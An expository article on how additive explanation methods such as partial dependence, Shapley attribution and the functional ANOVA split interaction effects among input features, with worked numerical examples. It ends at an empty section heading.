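# How additive explanations divide an interaction effect among features, and why the division is not unique

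## Additive explanations and interaction effects

An additive explanation describes a machine-learning model's output as the sum of a constant and one contribution from each input. It can show why a model gave a loan applicant a low score, or how a forecast of bicycle rentals changes with the weather. But the sum has no separate term for an effect that depends on two inputs together, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, if warm weather raises rentals only on dry days, the rise depends on both warmth and dryness. An additive explanation has to drop the interaction, fold it into the individual contributions, or split it among them.

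Additive explanation methods differ in how they divide an interaction effect among features. Partial dependence averages the model's predictions over the other inputs. Shapley attribution uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and boosted additive trees fit a sum of one-input curves to the data or to the model. These methods can produce different contributions for the same model even when every calculation is correct.

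### One prediction or the whole model

However complicated a trained model is inside, it computes a function. It takes the values of some features, the columns of a data table, and returns a number. This is the prediction function, F. In the Bikeshare data, one of the data sets in Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, there are 12 features, among them season, day of the week, temperature and humidity, and the number to predict is bicycle usage. (Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "feature" for a pattern in the network's internal activity, and *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) puts a similar question about interactions there. Here a feature is always an input.)

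A local additive explanation deals with a single case. It gives each feature one number, and the numbers have to add up:

F(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, takes φ₀ to be the prediction at a reference point, so the contributions sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the reference prediction. If a model forecasts 300 rentals for a certain day and 200 for the reference day, the contributions of the 12 features must total 100, though some may be negative.

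A global additive explanation covers the whole model. It replaces each number with a curve over the full range of the feature:

G(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) call such a curve a feature shape in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the same work. Reading the curve at a particular day's temperature gives the number for that day. Building a curve from local explanations is harder. The number for temperature in a local explanation may differ between two equally warm days, because it may also depend on humidity, so local explanations form a curve only after they are averaged.

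An additive explanation of a single case can always be exact, because its contributions only have to add up to the model's output for that case. A global explanation must use the same curves for every case, so it cannot exactly fit a model with an interaction.

### What an interaction is

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give the usual definition: two features interact if the change in F that results from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. For two yes/no features, with 1 for on and 0 for off, this is a matter of four numbers. Turning on feature 1 while feature 2 is on changes the prediction by F(1,1) − F(0,1). Turning it on while feature 2 is off changes the prediction by F(1,0) − F(0,0). The interaction is the gap between those two changes:

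I = F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

Starting with feature 2 leads to the same expression, so the quantity belongs to the pair and favours neither member.

The interaction effect I is zero exactly when F is additive. If F(x₁,x₂) = c + g(x₁) + h(x₂), then c and each value of g and h enter I as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign, so they cancel. Conversely, if I is zero, we can write F as a sum of the constant F(0,0), a contribution of F(1,0) − F(0,0) when feature 1 is on, and a contribution of F(0,1) − F(0,0) when feature 2 is on, with a feature that is off contributing zero. This sum equals F at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) by construction. It also equals F at (1,1), because I = 0 means that F(1,1) = F(1,0) + F(0,1) − F(0,0).

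Features with many values require one such difference for each pair of values, always against the same two reference levels. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) states the general result that the response to pairs of experimental conditions is additive if and only if all these differences are zero.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output. Suppose each of two drugs alone stops half the growth of a cell culture, and the drugs act independently. Together they stop 75% of it, because each halves the growth that remains after the other. Measured as the fraction of growth stopped, the interaction is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.25. Measured as the logarithm of the remaining growth, it is zero. Similarly, a classifier that is additive in log-odds is generally not additive in probabilities. One therefore has to specify which output F represents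 before dividing an interaction among features.

### The two-feature example

The methods disagree even on a very small function. Let F = 10·x₁·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 (on) or 0 (off), so F is 10 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. The table gives the value of F for each of the four combinations and how often each combination occurs under two data distributions, A and B.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | F | Share of cases in A | Share of cases in B |
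|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 10 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| on | off | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| off | on | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Here I = 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10. No strictly increasing rescaling of the output can remove this interaction, because three cells still share one value and the fourth is higher, so I stays positive.

It is also easy to work out how badly an additive function must fit. Let G be any additive function and let e be its error, F − G, in each cell. The difference I is zero for G and 10 for F, so

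e(1,1) − e(1,0) − e(0,1) + e(0,0) = 10

The absolute errors therefore total at least 10, and G is off by at least 2.5 in at least one cell. The error can be distributed among the cells in different ways. The function that is 0 everywhere is right in three cells and off by 10 in the fourth. The function 5x₁ + 5x₂ is right when both features are on or both are off, and off by 5 in each mixed cell. Which function is better depends on which cells matter, and one natural choice is to weight the cells by how often they occur under a given distribution of the features.

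Two features are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. The share of cases with each combination of values then equals the product of the features' separate shares. The features in distribution A are independent, since each is on in half the cases and each combination occurs in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them. In B, feature 1 is on in 50% of cases and feature 2 in 60%, so both would be on in 30% if the features were independent. They are dependent, because both are on in 40% of cases. Feature 2 is on 80% of the time when feature 1 is on, but only 40% of the time when feature 1 is off.

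Dependence, which describes which feature values tend to occur together in the data, is easily confused with interaction, which is a property of F. The function in the table has an interaction of 10 under both A and B, although its average prediction is 2.5 under A and 4 under B. A perfectly additive model, which has no interactions, can still have strongly dependent features.

Dependence between features still matters for additive explanations. In the bicycle data, temperature and "feeling" temperature have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the recorded rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, left the feeling-temperature column unchanged, retrained a neural network on the altered data and computed an additive explanation of it. The explanation had a bump in the curve for temperature and another in the curve for feeling temperature. This may be partly because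 a network can learn the doubling from either of two almost identical columns. But a reader cannot tell from the curves which column the researchers used to choose the rentals they doubled.

### How much of the 10 belongs to each feature?

The prediction is 0 when both features are off or only one is on, and 10 when both are on. Tan and colleagues distinguish three ways of reporting each feature's effect, and take some of the names from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a function's inputs drive the variation in its output.

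The main effect gives each feature only the effect it has alone, which leaves out the interaction. Here both contributions are 0 although the prediction rose by 10, so a reader would conclude that neither feature matters. The example is built to make this undercount as large as possible, but the loss can also be large in fitted models. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares standalone and interaction effects across six data sets and six types of model, and reports that interactions make up 42 to 79% of the explained effect. Those percentages are based on ten test cases per pairing of data set and model, and they depend on the paper's own definition of a standalone effect. How often interactions occur also varies widely. They were active in 78 to 90% of feature-and-case combinations for Californian house prices, where the location features act jointly, but in only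 7 to 17% for two data sets with many yes/no columns.

The total effect counts the interaction in full for every feature that takes part in it. Each feature now gets 10, so the contributions sum to 20, twice the rise they are supposed to explain. Each number is correct on its own, because switching off either feature while the other stays on lowers the prediction by 10. But adding them counts the same 10 twice. If three features took part, the sum would count the interaction three times.

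A distributed effect divides an interaction among the features involved. If an interaction between two features contributes 10, giving 5 to each produces the correct total, but so does giving 7 to one and 3 to the other. The requirement that contributions add up to the total does not favour the even split. Tan and colleagues classify both Shapley attribution and explanations that fit the closest additive function to the model as distributed effects, so the term covers more than one way of splitting. They regard neither the main effect nor the total effect as the "right" allocation, but keep both as reference points between which the splitting methods can be placed.

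In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) derive much the same scale using a different approach. They distinguish pure, partial and full effects, which give different weights to an interaction. These weights are 0, 1/2 and 1 for a two-feature interaction, and 0, 1/3 and 1 for a three-feature interaction. The partial effect's weight comes from splitting the interaction equally among its features.

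Most people do seem to choose an equal split. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested this on 34 people recruited online, who didn't need to know anything about machine learning. The participants saw a small decision tree for the risk of a disease, with fever and cough as its two features. As in the example here, the risk was high only when both symptoms were present. They learned that the risk of a patient with both had gone up from 20 to 80, and divided the 60 points between the symptoms as they saw fit. Equal shares were the most common answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, which was at the top of the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough. This is decent evidence about intuition in a symmetric case with a simple story, but weak evidence about asymmetric ones. Even here, the order of the branches apparently influenced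 some participants.

The experimenters also chose the starting point for the participants. They set it at 20, the average risk, so the participants had 60 points to share out rather than 80. In the two-feature example, starting from the average prediction would leave 7.5 to share under distribution A and 6 under B, while starting with both features off leaves 10. The starting point can also change how the credit is divided. Sarpong and Commey show that, for the product of two features, starting with both off divides the credit evenly, while starting with feature 1 on and feature 2 off gives all of it to feature 2, because only feature 2 then changes. They treat both answers as valid, each for the comparison it makes.

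Each feature's share of the 10 thus depends on a reference, the baseline point or distribution that supplies values or weights for the features not being examined. It also depends on a sharing rule, which divides any joint effect that remains once the reference is chosen.

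## Why a function does not determine its own main effects

Suppose an analyst knows a prediction function exactly, down to its value at every combination of features. It might seem that she could then read off the part of the output that comes from feature 1 alone. With two features, she would be looking for the terms in

F(x₁,x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁,x₂)

where f₀ is a constant, f₁ and f₂ are the main effects and f₁₂ is the interaction term. But take any function g of x₁, add it to the main effect and subtract it from the interaction term:

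F(x₁,x₂) = f₀ + [f₁(x₁) + g(x₁)] + f₂(x₂) + [f₁₂(x₁,x₂) − g(x₁)]

Every prediction stays the same, and the last bracket is still a function of x₁ and x₂, so the equation doesn't rule out the new version. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives a deliberately silly example, in which the main effect of feature 1 is 2x₁ plus the number of shoes the reader owns. The interaction term is whatever remains, so the sum is still F.

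More data would not help, because data provide information only about the sum of the terms. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes how training runs with different initial values can produce models with quite different interpretations, and how interaction terms can capture effects that single-feature terms could have captured.

If F is additive and we leave out the interaction term, F determines its main effects up to constants. If g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) and h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) both equal F everywhere, then g₁ − h₁ = h₂ − g₂. The left side depends only on x₁ and the right side only on x₂, so both must be constant.

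### One function written with AND, OR and XOR

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the problem in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, using three logical operations on yes/no features. AND is true when both features are on, OR when at least one is on, and XOR when exactly one is on. The same function can be represented with an interaction term built from any of the three. Here is their demonstration applied to the two-feature example, F = 10·x₁·x₂.

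| Interaction term | Constant | Main effect of each feature (off / on) | Interaction: both on | Interaction: one on | Interaction: both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10·AND | 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −10·OR | 0 | 0 / 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| −5·XOR | 0 | 0 / 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| XOR, centred | 2.5 | −2.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Both rows give a prediction of 10 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. In the AND version, neither feature adds anything by itself. In the OR version, each feature adds 10 by itself, and there is a single penalty of 10 if at least one is on. Someone who looked only at the main effects would draw opposite conclusions from the two rows.

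The interaction effect I, however, is 10 in every row when computed from the interaction term alone, because main effects and constants cancel out of it. So F fixes only this one combination of the four cells in the interaction table. Three of the cells can be chosen freely, and I then determines the fourth.

Lengerich and colleagues conclude that AND and OR are both the XOR interaction plus some main effects. This is correct except that the two interactions have opposite signs. The interaction I is +1 for AND, where the features reinforce each other, and −1 for OR, where they substitute for each other.

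### Shifting the centre of a product

With numerical features, statisticians often use the formula

F = a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂

This looks safer, because only one set of coefficients a, b, c and d fits a given F. But for any two numbers α and β, Lengerich and colleagues rewrite it as

F = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x₁ + (c + dα)x₂ + d(x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

Multiplying out the last product shows that the two formulas are equal. If a = 0, b = c = d = 1 and α = β = −1, the second formula becomes F = −1 + (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1), where both main effects are zero.

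The coefficient b + dβ is the slope of F in x₁ when x₂ equals β. The original b is therefore the slope at x₂ = 0, which may be of no particular interest. If x₂ is a temperature in degrees Celsius, b is the effect of x₁ at the freezing point of water. If we convert the temperature to Fahrenheit and refit the formula, b becomes the effect at 0 °F, or about −18 °C, although the function has not changed.

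Centring both features and requiring the interaction term to average to zero does not determine the main effects uniquely. If the features have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the average of (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β) is ρ + αβ, so the requirement is αβ = −ρ, which many pairs satisfy. For example, with b = c = d = 1 and ρ = 0.25, taking α = 0.25 and β = −1 makes the coefficient of x₁ zero and that of x₂ 1.25. Swapping α and β swaps the two coefficients.

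### The functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA, from "analysis of variance", imposes stronger averaging conditions. It goes back to a 1948 article by Hoeffding, and it writes F as a constant plus one term for every feature, every pair, every triple and so on. For the 12 features of the bicycle data that makes 2¹² = 4,096 terms. When the features are independent, each term except the constant must average to zero over each of its own features, whatever the values of the others. For two features this means

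E[f₁(X₁)] = 0 and E[f₂(X₂)] = 0

E[f₁₂(x₁,X₂)] = 0 for every x₁, and E[f₁₂(X₁,x₂)] = 0 for every x₂

where E stands for the average and a capital letter marks a feature that varies. These conditions block the transfer of effects between terms. If we subtracted g(x₁) from f₁₂, its average over feature 2 would fall from 0 to −g(x₁), which is allowed only if g is zero.

They also give a way to compute the terms. The average of F over both features is f₀. The average over feature 2 alone, with x₁ fixed, is f₀ + f₁(x₁). Subtracting the constant and both main effects from F leaves f₁₂. Under distribution A, where each feature is on half the time independently of the other, the average of 10·x₁·x₂ is 2.5. The average is 5 when feature 1 is on and 0 when it is off, so its main effect is 2.5 and −2.5 respectively. The interaction term f₁₂ is 2.5 when the features match and −2.5 when they differ, as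 in the last row of the table above.

The terms are uncorrelated when the features are independent, so their variances add up to the variance of F. The two main effects and the interaction each have variance 6.25, so the interaction accounts for a third of the total variance of 18.75.

That third depends on how often the features are on. If they stay independent but each is on with probability p, turning a feature on raises its main effect by 10p, and the interaction term is 10(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p).

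| Probability p that a feature is on | Main effect, on minus off | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5% |

The function is the same in all three rows, so a statement such as "interactions explain 5% of the variance" depends on both F and the weights. The decomposition is unique only once the weights are fixed. An analyst who is unsure of the weights has one decomposition for each candidate distribution. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) studies this situation.

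### Weighted averages for dependent features

When features are dependent, "average over feature 2 with x₁ fixed" becomes ambiguous. We could average over all values of feature 2 in the data, or only over those that occur together with x₁. Hooker proposed a solution in 2007, building on work by Stone, which uses a weight w for each combination of feature values. The terms must still sum to F, but the condition on the interaction term is now

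Σ w(x₁,x₂)·f₁₂(x₁,x₂) = 0, summing over x₂ for every x₁, and over x₁ for every x₂

If the weights are the shares of the combinations in the data, this means that f₁₂ averages to zero among the cases that have a given value of either feature. It is then uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone. The literature calls this hierarchical orthogonality, because it requires a term to be uncorrelated only with terms that use fewer of the same features. The two main effects may be correlated with each other. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) explains that this requirement is weaker than the classical one, some of whose consequences cannot hold when the features are dependent.

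We can solve the conditions by hand for distribution B, where both features are on in 40% of cases. The weighted interaction values must cancel in every row and every column of the two-by-two table. So weight times value has the same size t in all four cells, with a plus sign where the features match and a minus sign where they differ. Each interaction value is therefore t divided by the weight, with that sign. The difference I must equal 10, which gives

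t·(1/0.4 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.2 + 1/0.3) = 10, so t = 0.48

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Share of cases in B | F | Interaction term | Constant and main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.4 | 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| on | off | 0.1 | 0 | −4.8 | 4.8 |
| off | on | 0.2 | 0 | −2.4 | 2.4 |
| off | off | 0.3 | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

The last column is additive, with feature 1 adding 6.4 when turned on and feature 2 adding 4. Under distribution A, each added 5. The formula for F treats the features identically, so the difference between 6.4 and 4 comes entirely from the weights. The largest interaction value falls in the rarest cell, where a poor fit by the main effects adds least to the weighted error.

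It would be convenient if we could still get the main effect from a simple average of F, as we did under independence. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, gives an identity that shows why we can't. With the constant written separately, it is

E[F | x₁] = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + E[f₂(X₂) | x₁]

The average of F among cases with a given x₁ also includes the average effect of feature 2 in those cases. In distribution B, the average prediction is 8 when feature 1 is on and 0 when it is off. Feature 1 accounts for 6.4 of that gap. The other 1.6 comes from feature 2, which adds 4 and is on 80% of the time when feature 1 is on but 40% of the time when it is off (4 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 1.6). Because the averages combine the effects of both features, one has to solve for all the terms at once.

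Until recently, the terms were known to exist, but there was no general formula for them. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives one for categorical features. The formula generalises the division by weights used above. For each set of features, it uses functions equal to −1, 0 or 1 divided by the probability of those features' values. F is a weighted sum of these functions, and the coefficients are found by solving a system of linear equations. An ordinary computer can solve the system exactly for tables with up to about 10,000 combinations of feature values.

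A companion paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), extends this to continuous features. It replaces the numerators with products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials on an interval, and the probabilities with densities. The paper proves that the resulting functions form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in them, and a small change in the function changes the coefficients only slightly. The terms of the expansion that use exactly the features in a given set add up to the functional ANOVA term for that set. The decomposition can therefore be found by estimating the coefficients, although the paper leaves open how fast such estimates converge.

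### When combinations are missing

These uniqueness results require weights that cover every combination of feature values. The theorem for continuous features assumes a density that stays above some positive number throughout a rectangular box. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) uses a more flexible condition. For any division of the features into two groups, the joint density must be at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. For categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues require every combination to have a positive probability.

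They illustrate the failure with two yes/no features that are always equal. If this were true in the two-feature example, 10x₁, 10x₂ and 5x₁ + 5x₂ would all match F on every case that can occur, and the weights would not determine which to choose. The division also changes if only one cell is missing. If feature 1 were never on without feature 2, F would equal 10x₁ in the three remaining cells, so there would be no interaction to explain and feature 2 would get nothing.

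Real data sets usually contain only a small fraction of the possible feature combinations. The Mushrooms data set that Ferrere and colleagues use has 22 categorical features with about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, of which it contains 8,124. Main effects alone reproduce the classifier's output almost perfectly on this data set. The missing combinations don't fully explain this fit, since only 86 of their basis functions are enough to match 8,124 rows. But the fit doesn't show how the model behaves on combinations outside the table. In their poker data, by contrast, main effects explain 0.3% of the variance, as one would expect when the value of a hand depends on how the cards combine.

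### Baseline, marginal and conditional references

Hooker's conditions are one way to use a reference. Fumagalli and colleagues, whose pure, partial and full effects give an interaction different weights, also distinguish three ways to fill in the features that are not being examined:

- A baseline reference sets them to a fixed point b.
- A marginal reference averages over their values in the data, ignoring the values of the features being examined.
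- A conditional reference averages only over cases that share the values of the features being examined.

In each case, the main effect is the average of F with one feature known, minus the constant, and the interaction term is the remainder. The AND and OR tables are baseline decompositions. A baseline with both features off gives the AND version, and one with both features on gives the OR version, apart from constants.

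The three references are easiest to compare on the product F = x₁x₂, for which Fumagalli and colleagues work out every term. Let the features be normally distributed with means μ₁ and μ₂, variance 1 and correlation ρ.

| Reference | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline b | b₁b₂ | b₂(x₁ − b₁) | (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) |
| Marginal | μ₁μ₂ + ρ | μ₂(x₁ − μ₁) − ρ | (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) + ρ |
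| Conditional | μ₁μ₂ + ρ | (x₁ − μ₁)(μ₂ + ρx₁) − ρ | (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) + ρ − ρx₁(x₁ − μ₁) − ρx₂(x₂ − μ₂) |

Under a baseline, the main effect is a straight line with slope b₂, so the point chosen determines whether it rises, falls or stays flat. Under a marginal reference, the slope is the mean of the other feature, and the correlation only moves the line up or down. Under a conditional reference, the main effect is a parabola unless the correlation is zero.

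The contrast is sharpest when both means are zero. The marginal main effect is then flat, while the conditional one is ρ(x₁² − 1). This is U-shaped for a positive correlation because x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, so their product tends to be large and positive when x₁ is far from zero in either direction. Hooker's weighted decomposition gives a shallower parabola. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026) gives it as ρ(x₁² − 1)/(1 + ρ²). With a correlation of 0.5, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 leaves its marginal main effect unchanged, but raises the conditional one by 2 and Hooker's by 1.6.

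The gap between 2 and 1.6 has the same cause as the gap between 8 and 6.4 in distribution B. A conditional average attributes to x₁ effects that belong partly to x₂, and vice versa, so the interaction term has to subtract the excess. This happens even when the function has no interaction. For the additive function x₁ + x₂ with zero means, the conditional main effects are (1 + ρ)x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂, so the "interaction" term must be −ρ(x₁ + x₂) for the terms to sum to the function. In Hooker's decomposition, the interaction term of an additive function is zero, as it should be under our definition of I.

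An explanation can also give credit to features that the function ignores. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a correctly specified linear model to 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with a fourth, unused feature, and explained the prediction at the point where all four features equal 1. When the features had pairwise correlations of 0.9, the conditional reference gave the unused feature as large an individual effect as each of the other three. Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for, and deciding that is part of choosing a reference.

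In Hooker's version, the interaction's share of the variance for the product x₁x₂ with zero means is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²)², where ρ is the correlation between the features. That is 100% when the features are uncorrelated, 36% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1% at 0.9. As the correlation approaches 1, x₂ becomes a copy of x₁ and the product becomes x₁², which a single-feature curve can represent. Strongly correlated features can therefore make a model look almost additive even when its formula is a pure product.

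Analysts can avoid mixing a feature's own effect with the effects of its correlated partners by using independent weights, even though the features are dependent. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) discusses this option. With these weights, however, the terms are generally correlated in the data, and the averages include combinations of values that rarely or never occur.

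These differences would not have appeared if the features had been independent and the baseline had been at the mean. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that all three references then agree for any function that, like x₁x₂, is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. Toy examples often meet these conditions, so they tend to hide the effect of choosing a reference.

### What a curve can absorb

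Suppose researchers test an explanation method on a function they wrote themselves, F = g(x₄) + h(x₃,x₄). Because h may contain a main effect of x₄, the method's curve for x₄ can differ from g without absorbing any of the interaction.

For example, let F = 2x₄ + x₃x₄, where x₃ is independent of x₄ and averages 0.5. Averaging over x₃ gives x₄ a slope of 2.5, which is 0.5 more than in g = 2x₄. But we can also write the same function as F = 2.5x₄ + (x₃ − 0.5)x₄, and then the averaged curve matches the first term exactly. Treating 2x₄ as the right answer amounts to choosing x₃ = 0 as the baseline, because the product x₃x₄ is zero there. If instead h = x₃x₄ + x₄², then h changes with x₄ whatever value or average we substitute for x₃, so the written g is not the main effect under any baseline or marginal reference.

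The chapter *Functional Decomposition* uses the example x₁x₂, with both features positive. The formula has no separate term for x₁, yet raising x₁ always raises the prediction, by 1 per unit when x₂ = 1 and by 10 when x₂ = 10. So x₁ can reasonably be said to have an effect of its own, and an upward slope in its curve need not come from the interaction. To show that a method absorbs an interaction, one has to state a reference, work out the main effect under it, and count as absorbed only what the curve contains beyond that effect.

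### The scale of the output

Taking the logarithm removes the interaction from x₁x₂ when both features are positive, as it did in the two-drug example, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. It also removes much of the ambiguity about the main effects. The main effect of x₁ is now log x₁, up to a constant, under any baseline, under the marginal reference and in Hooker's decomposition. For x₁x₂ itself, even the direction of the main effect depended on the baseline. But the logarithm is a different output, so its decomposition can't be used to answer questions about x₁x₂.

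A classifier's prediction can be expressed as a probability or as log-odds. If p is the predicted probability of a disease, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), and many models add up contributions on that scale before converting the total to a probability. For example, a model might add 2 to the log-odds for each of two symptoms, with no interaction. The table shows the probabilities for three groups of patients who start from different log-odds, perhaps because of their age.

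| Log-odds with no symptoms | Probability: no symptoms | Probability: one symptom | Probability: both symptoms | Interaction I in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

In probabilities, the symptoms reinforce each other in the low-risk group, add up in the middle group and partly substitute for each other in the high-risk group. Because the interaction between the symptoms changes with age, there is also a three-way interaction among the features. None of these interactions exists in log-odds.

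Researchers use both scales. *Functional ANOVA Models for Generalized Regression* (Huang, 1998) applies the decomposition to a regression's predictor function, which is the log-odds in logistic regression. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Ferrere and colleagues decompose a network's predicted probability that an image shows a 3.

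## Partial dependence: averaging over the other features

Partial dependence uses the marginal reference described by Fumagalli and colleagues and turns it into a curve. Jerome Friedman introduced the method in 2001. For temperature in the bicycle data, the steps are:

1. Choose a temperature, for example 20 °C.
2. Write 20 into the temperature column of every row, and leave the other 11 columns as they are.
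3. Run the model on each altered row and average the predictions. This average is the height of the curve at 20 °C.
4. Repeat for a grid of temperatures and join the points.

For feature j at the value z, this gives

PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) · Σ F(z, other features of row i), summing over the n rows

An analyst who wants an additive explanation cannot simply add these curves up. As Tan and colleagues explain, each curve has an average height close to the average prediction, so the sum of 12 curves would be about 12 times too high. The remedy is to centre each curve, by subtracting its own average over the data, and then to add the average prediction once:

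G(x) = average prediction + Σ [PDⱼ(xⱼ) − average of PDⱼ], summing over the features j

Ten rows can represent distribution B in the two-feature example. Both features are on in four rows, only feature 1 in one row, only feature 2 in two rows, and neither in three. If we turn feature 1 on in all ten rows, feature 2 is still on in six of them, so the model predicts 10 six times and 0 four times, an average of 6. If we turn feature 1 off in all ten rows, the average is 0, so the curve for feature 1 rises by 6. The curve for feature 2 rises by 5, because feature 1 is on in five of the ten rows. Under distribution A, each feature is on in half the rows and both curves rise by 5.

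### The part of an interaction that enters the curve

Suppose a model adds 100 rentals for warm weather on dry days and none on wet days. If 70% of the days in the data are dry, the partial dependence curve rises by 70 between cold and warm. This is the correct average, although warmth does not add 70 rentals on any single day.

For the product F = x₁x₂, we hold x₁ fixed and average over x₂, so the curve for x₁ is x₁ times the mean of x₂. For any product g(x₁)·h(x₂), the curve is g(x₁) times the mean of h(x₂), so it has the shape of g, but its scale depends on the other feature. If the mean of h is negative, the curve is upside down, and if the mean is zero, the curve is flat, even if x₁ strongly affects individual predictions.

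Tan and colleagues use a test function that contains x₁x₂ and |x₃|^(2|x₄|), with independent features uniform between −1 and 1. The product x₁x₂ adds nothing to the curves for x₁ and x₂, because both features have mean zero. When they trained a neural network on this function, every additive explanation they drew for these two features looked as it would have without the product.

The term |x₃|^(2|x₄|) does add something to the curve for x₄. To find out how much, fix x₄ and write a for |x₄|. The density of x₃ is 1/2 between −1 and 1, and the term has the same value at x₃ and −x₃, so its average is

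½ ∫₋₁¹ |x₃|^(2a) dx₃ = ∫₀¹ t^(2a) dt = 1/(2a + 1)

The curve for x₄ therefore gains 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which has a sharp peak of 1 at x₄ = 0 and falls to 1/3 at x₄ = ±1. The test function also contains exp(−2x₄²), which has a rounded peak and falls from 1 to 0.14 over the same range. Together they form a curve that is higher and more pointed than exp(−2x₄²) alone.

Tan and colleagues call exp(−2x₄²) the main effect of x₄ and call the sum of the two expressions its total effect. Under the uniform reference, however, both expressions, once centred, are part of the main effect, so the higher peak contains no pure interaction.

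Averaging over x₄ instead gives the contribution to the curve for x₃, which is (x₃² − 1)/ln(x₃²). It rises from 0 at x₃ = 0 to 1 at x₃ = ±1. The curve for x₃ accounts for 62% of the variance of |x₃|^(2|x₄|) and the curve for x₄ for 31%, which leaves only 7% for the pure interaction. The term x₁x₂ also looks like an interaction in the formula, but the pure interaction accounts for all of its variance, so the partial dependence curves retain none of it.

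### Curves for individual cases

The partial dependence curve alone doesn't show how much variation between rows the averaging has removed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each row of the data to show how the prediction changes when one feature varies and the row's other features stay fixed. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve.

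In the two-feature example under distribution A, half the individual curves for feature 1 rise by 10 because feature 2 is on in those rows, and the other half are flat. The partial dependence curve rises by 5, which doesn't match the curve for any row.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated a case in which the averaging removes nearly everything. The outcome was

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

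where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and all three features are uniform between −1 and 1. The slope in X₂ is 5 for half the rows and −5 for the other half. They fitted boosted trees to 1,000 simulated rows. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was almost flat, while the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

If a feature takes part in no interaction, F is a function of that feature plus a function of the others, so the individual curves are parallel. Conversely, if the individual curves are parallel, the feature takes part in no interaction. A partial dependence curve doesn't show whether they are parallel, since parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average.

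Differences in slope can be hard to see when the curves start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift the curves to a common starting point. They did this for a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that predicts the median house price in each census tract of Boston. The partial dependence curve for house age was nearly flat, but the shifted individual curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts with larger houses and fall in tracts with smaller ones. This suggests that age interacts with the number of rooms, although it could instead interact with another feature that is correlated with the number of rooms.

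Individual curves are less useful for large data sets. *VINE* (2019) points out that thousands of overlapping lines can hide the interesting ones, and that the curves inherit the other weaknesses of partial dependence.

### The closest additive function under independence

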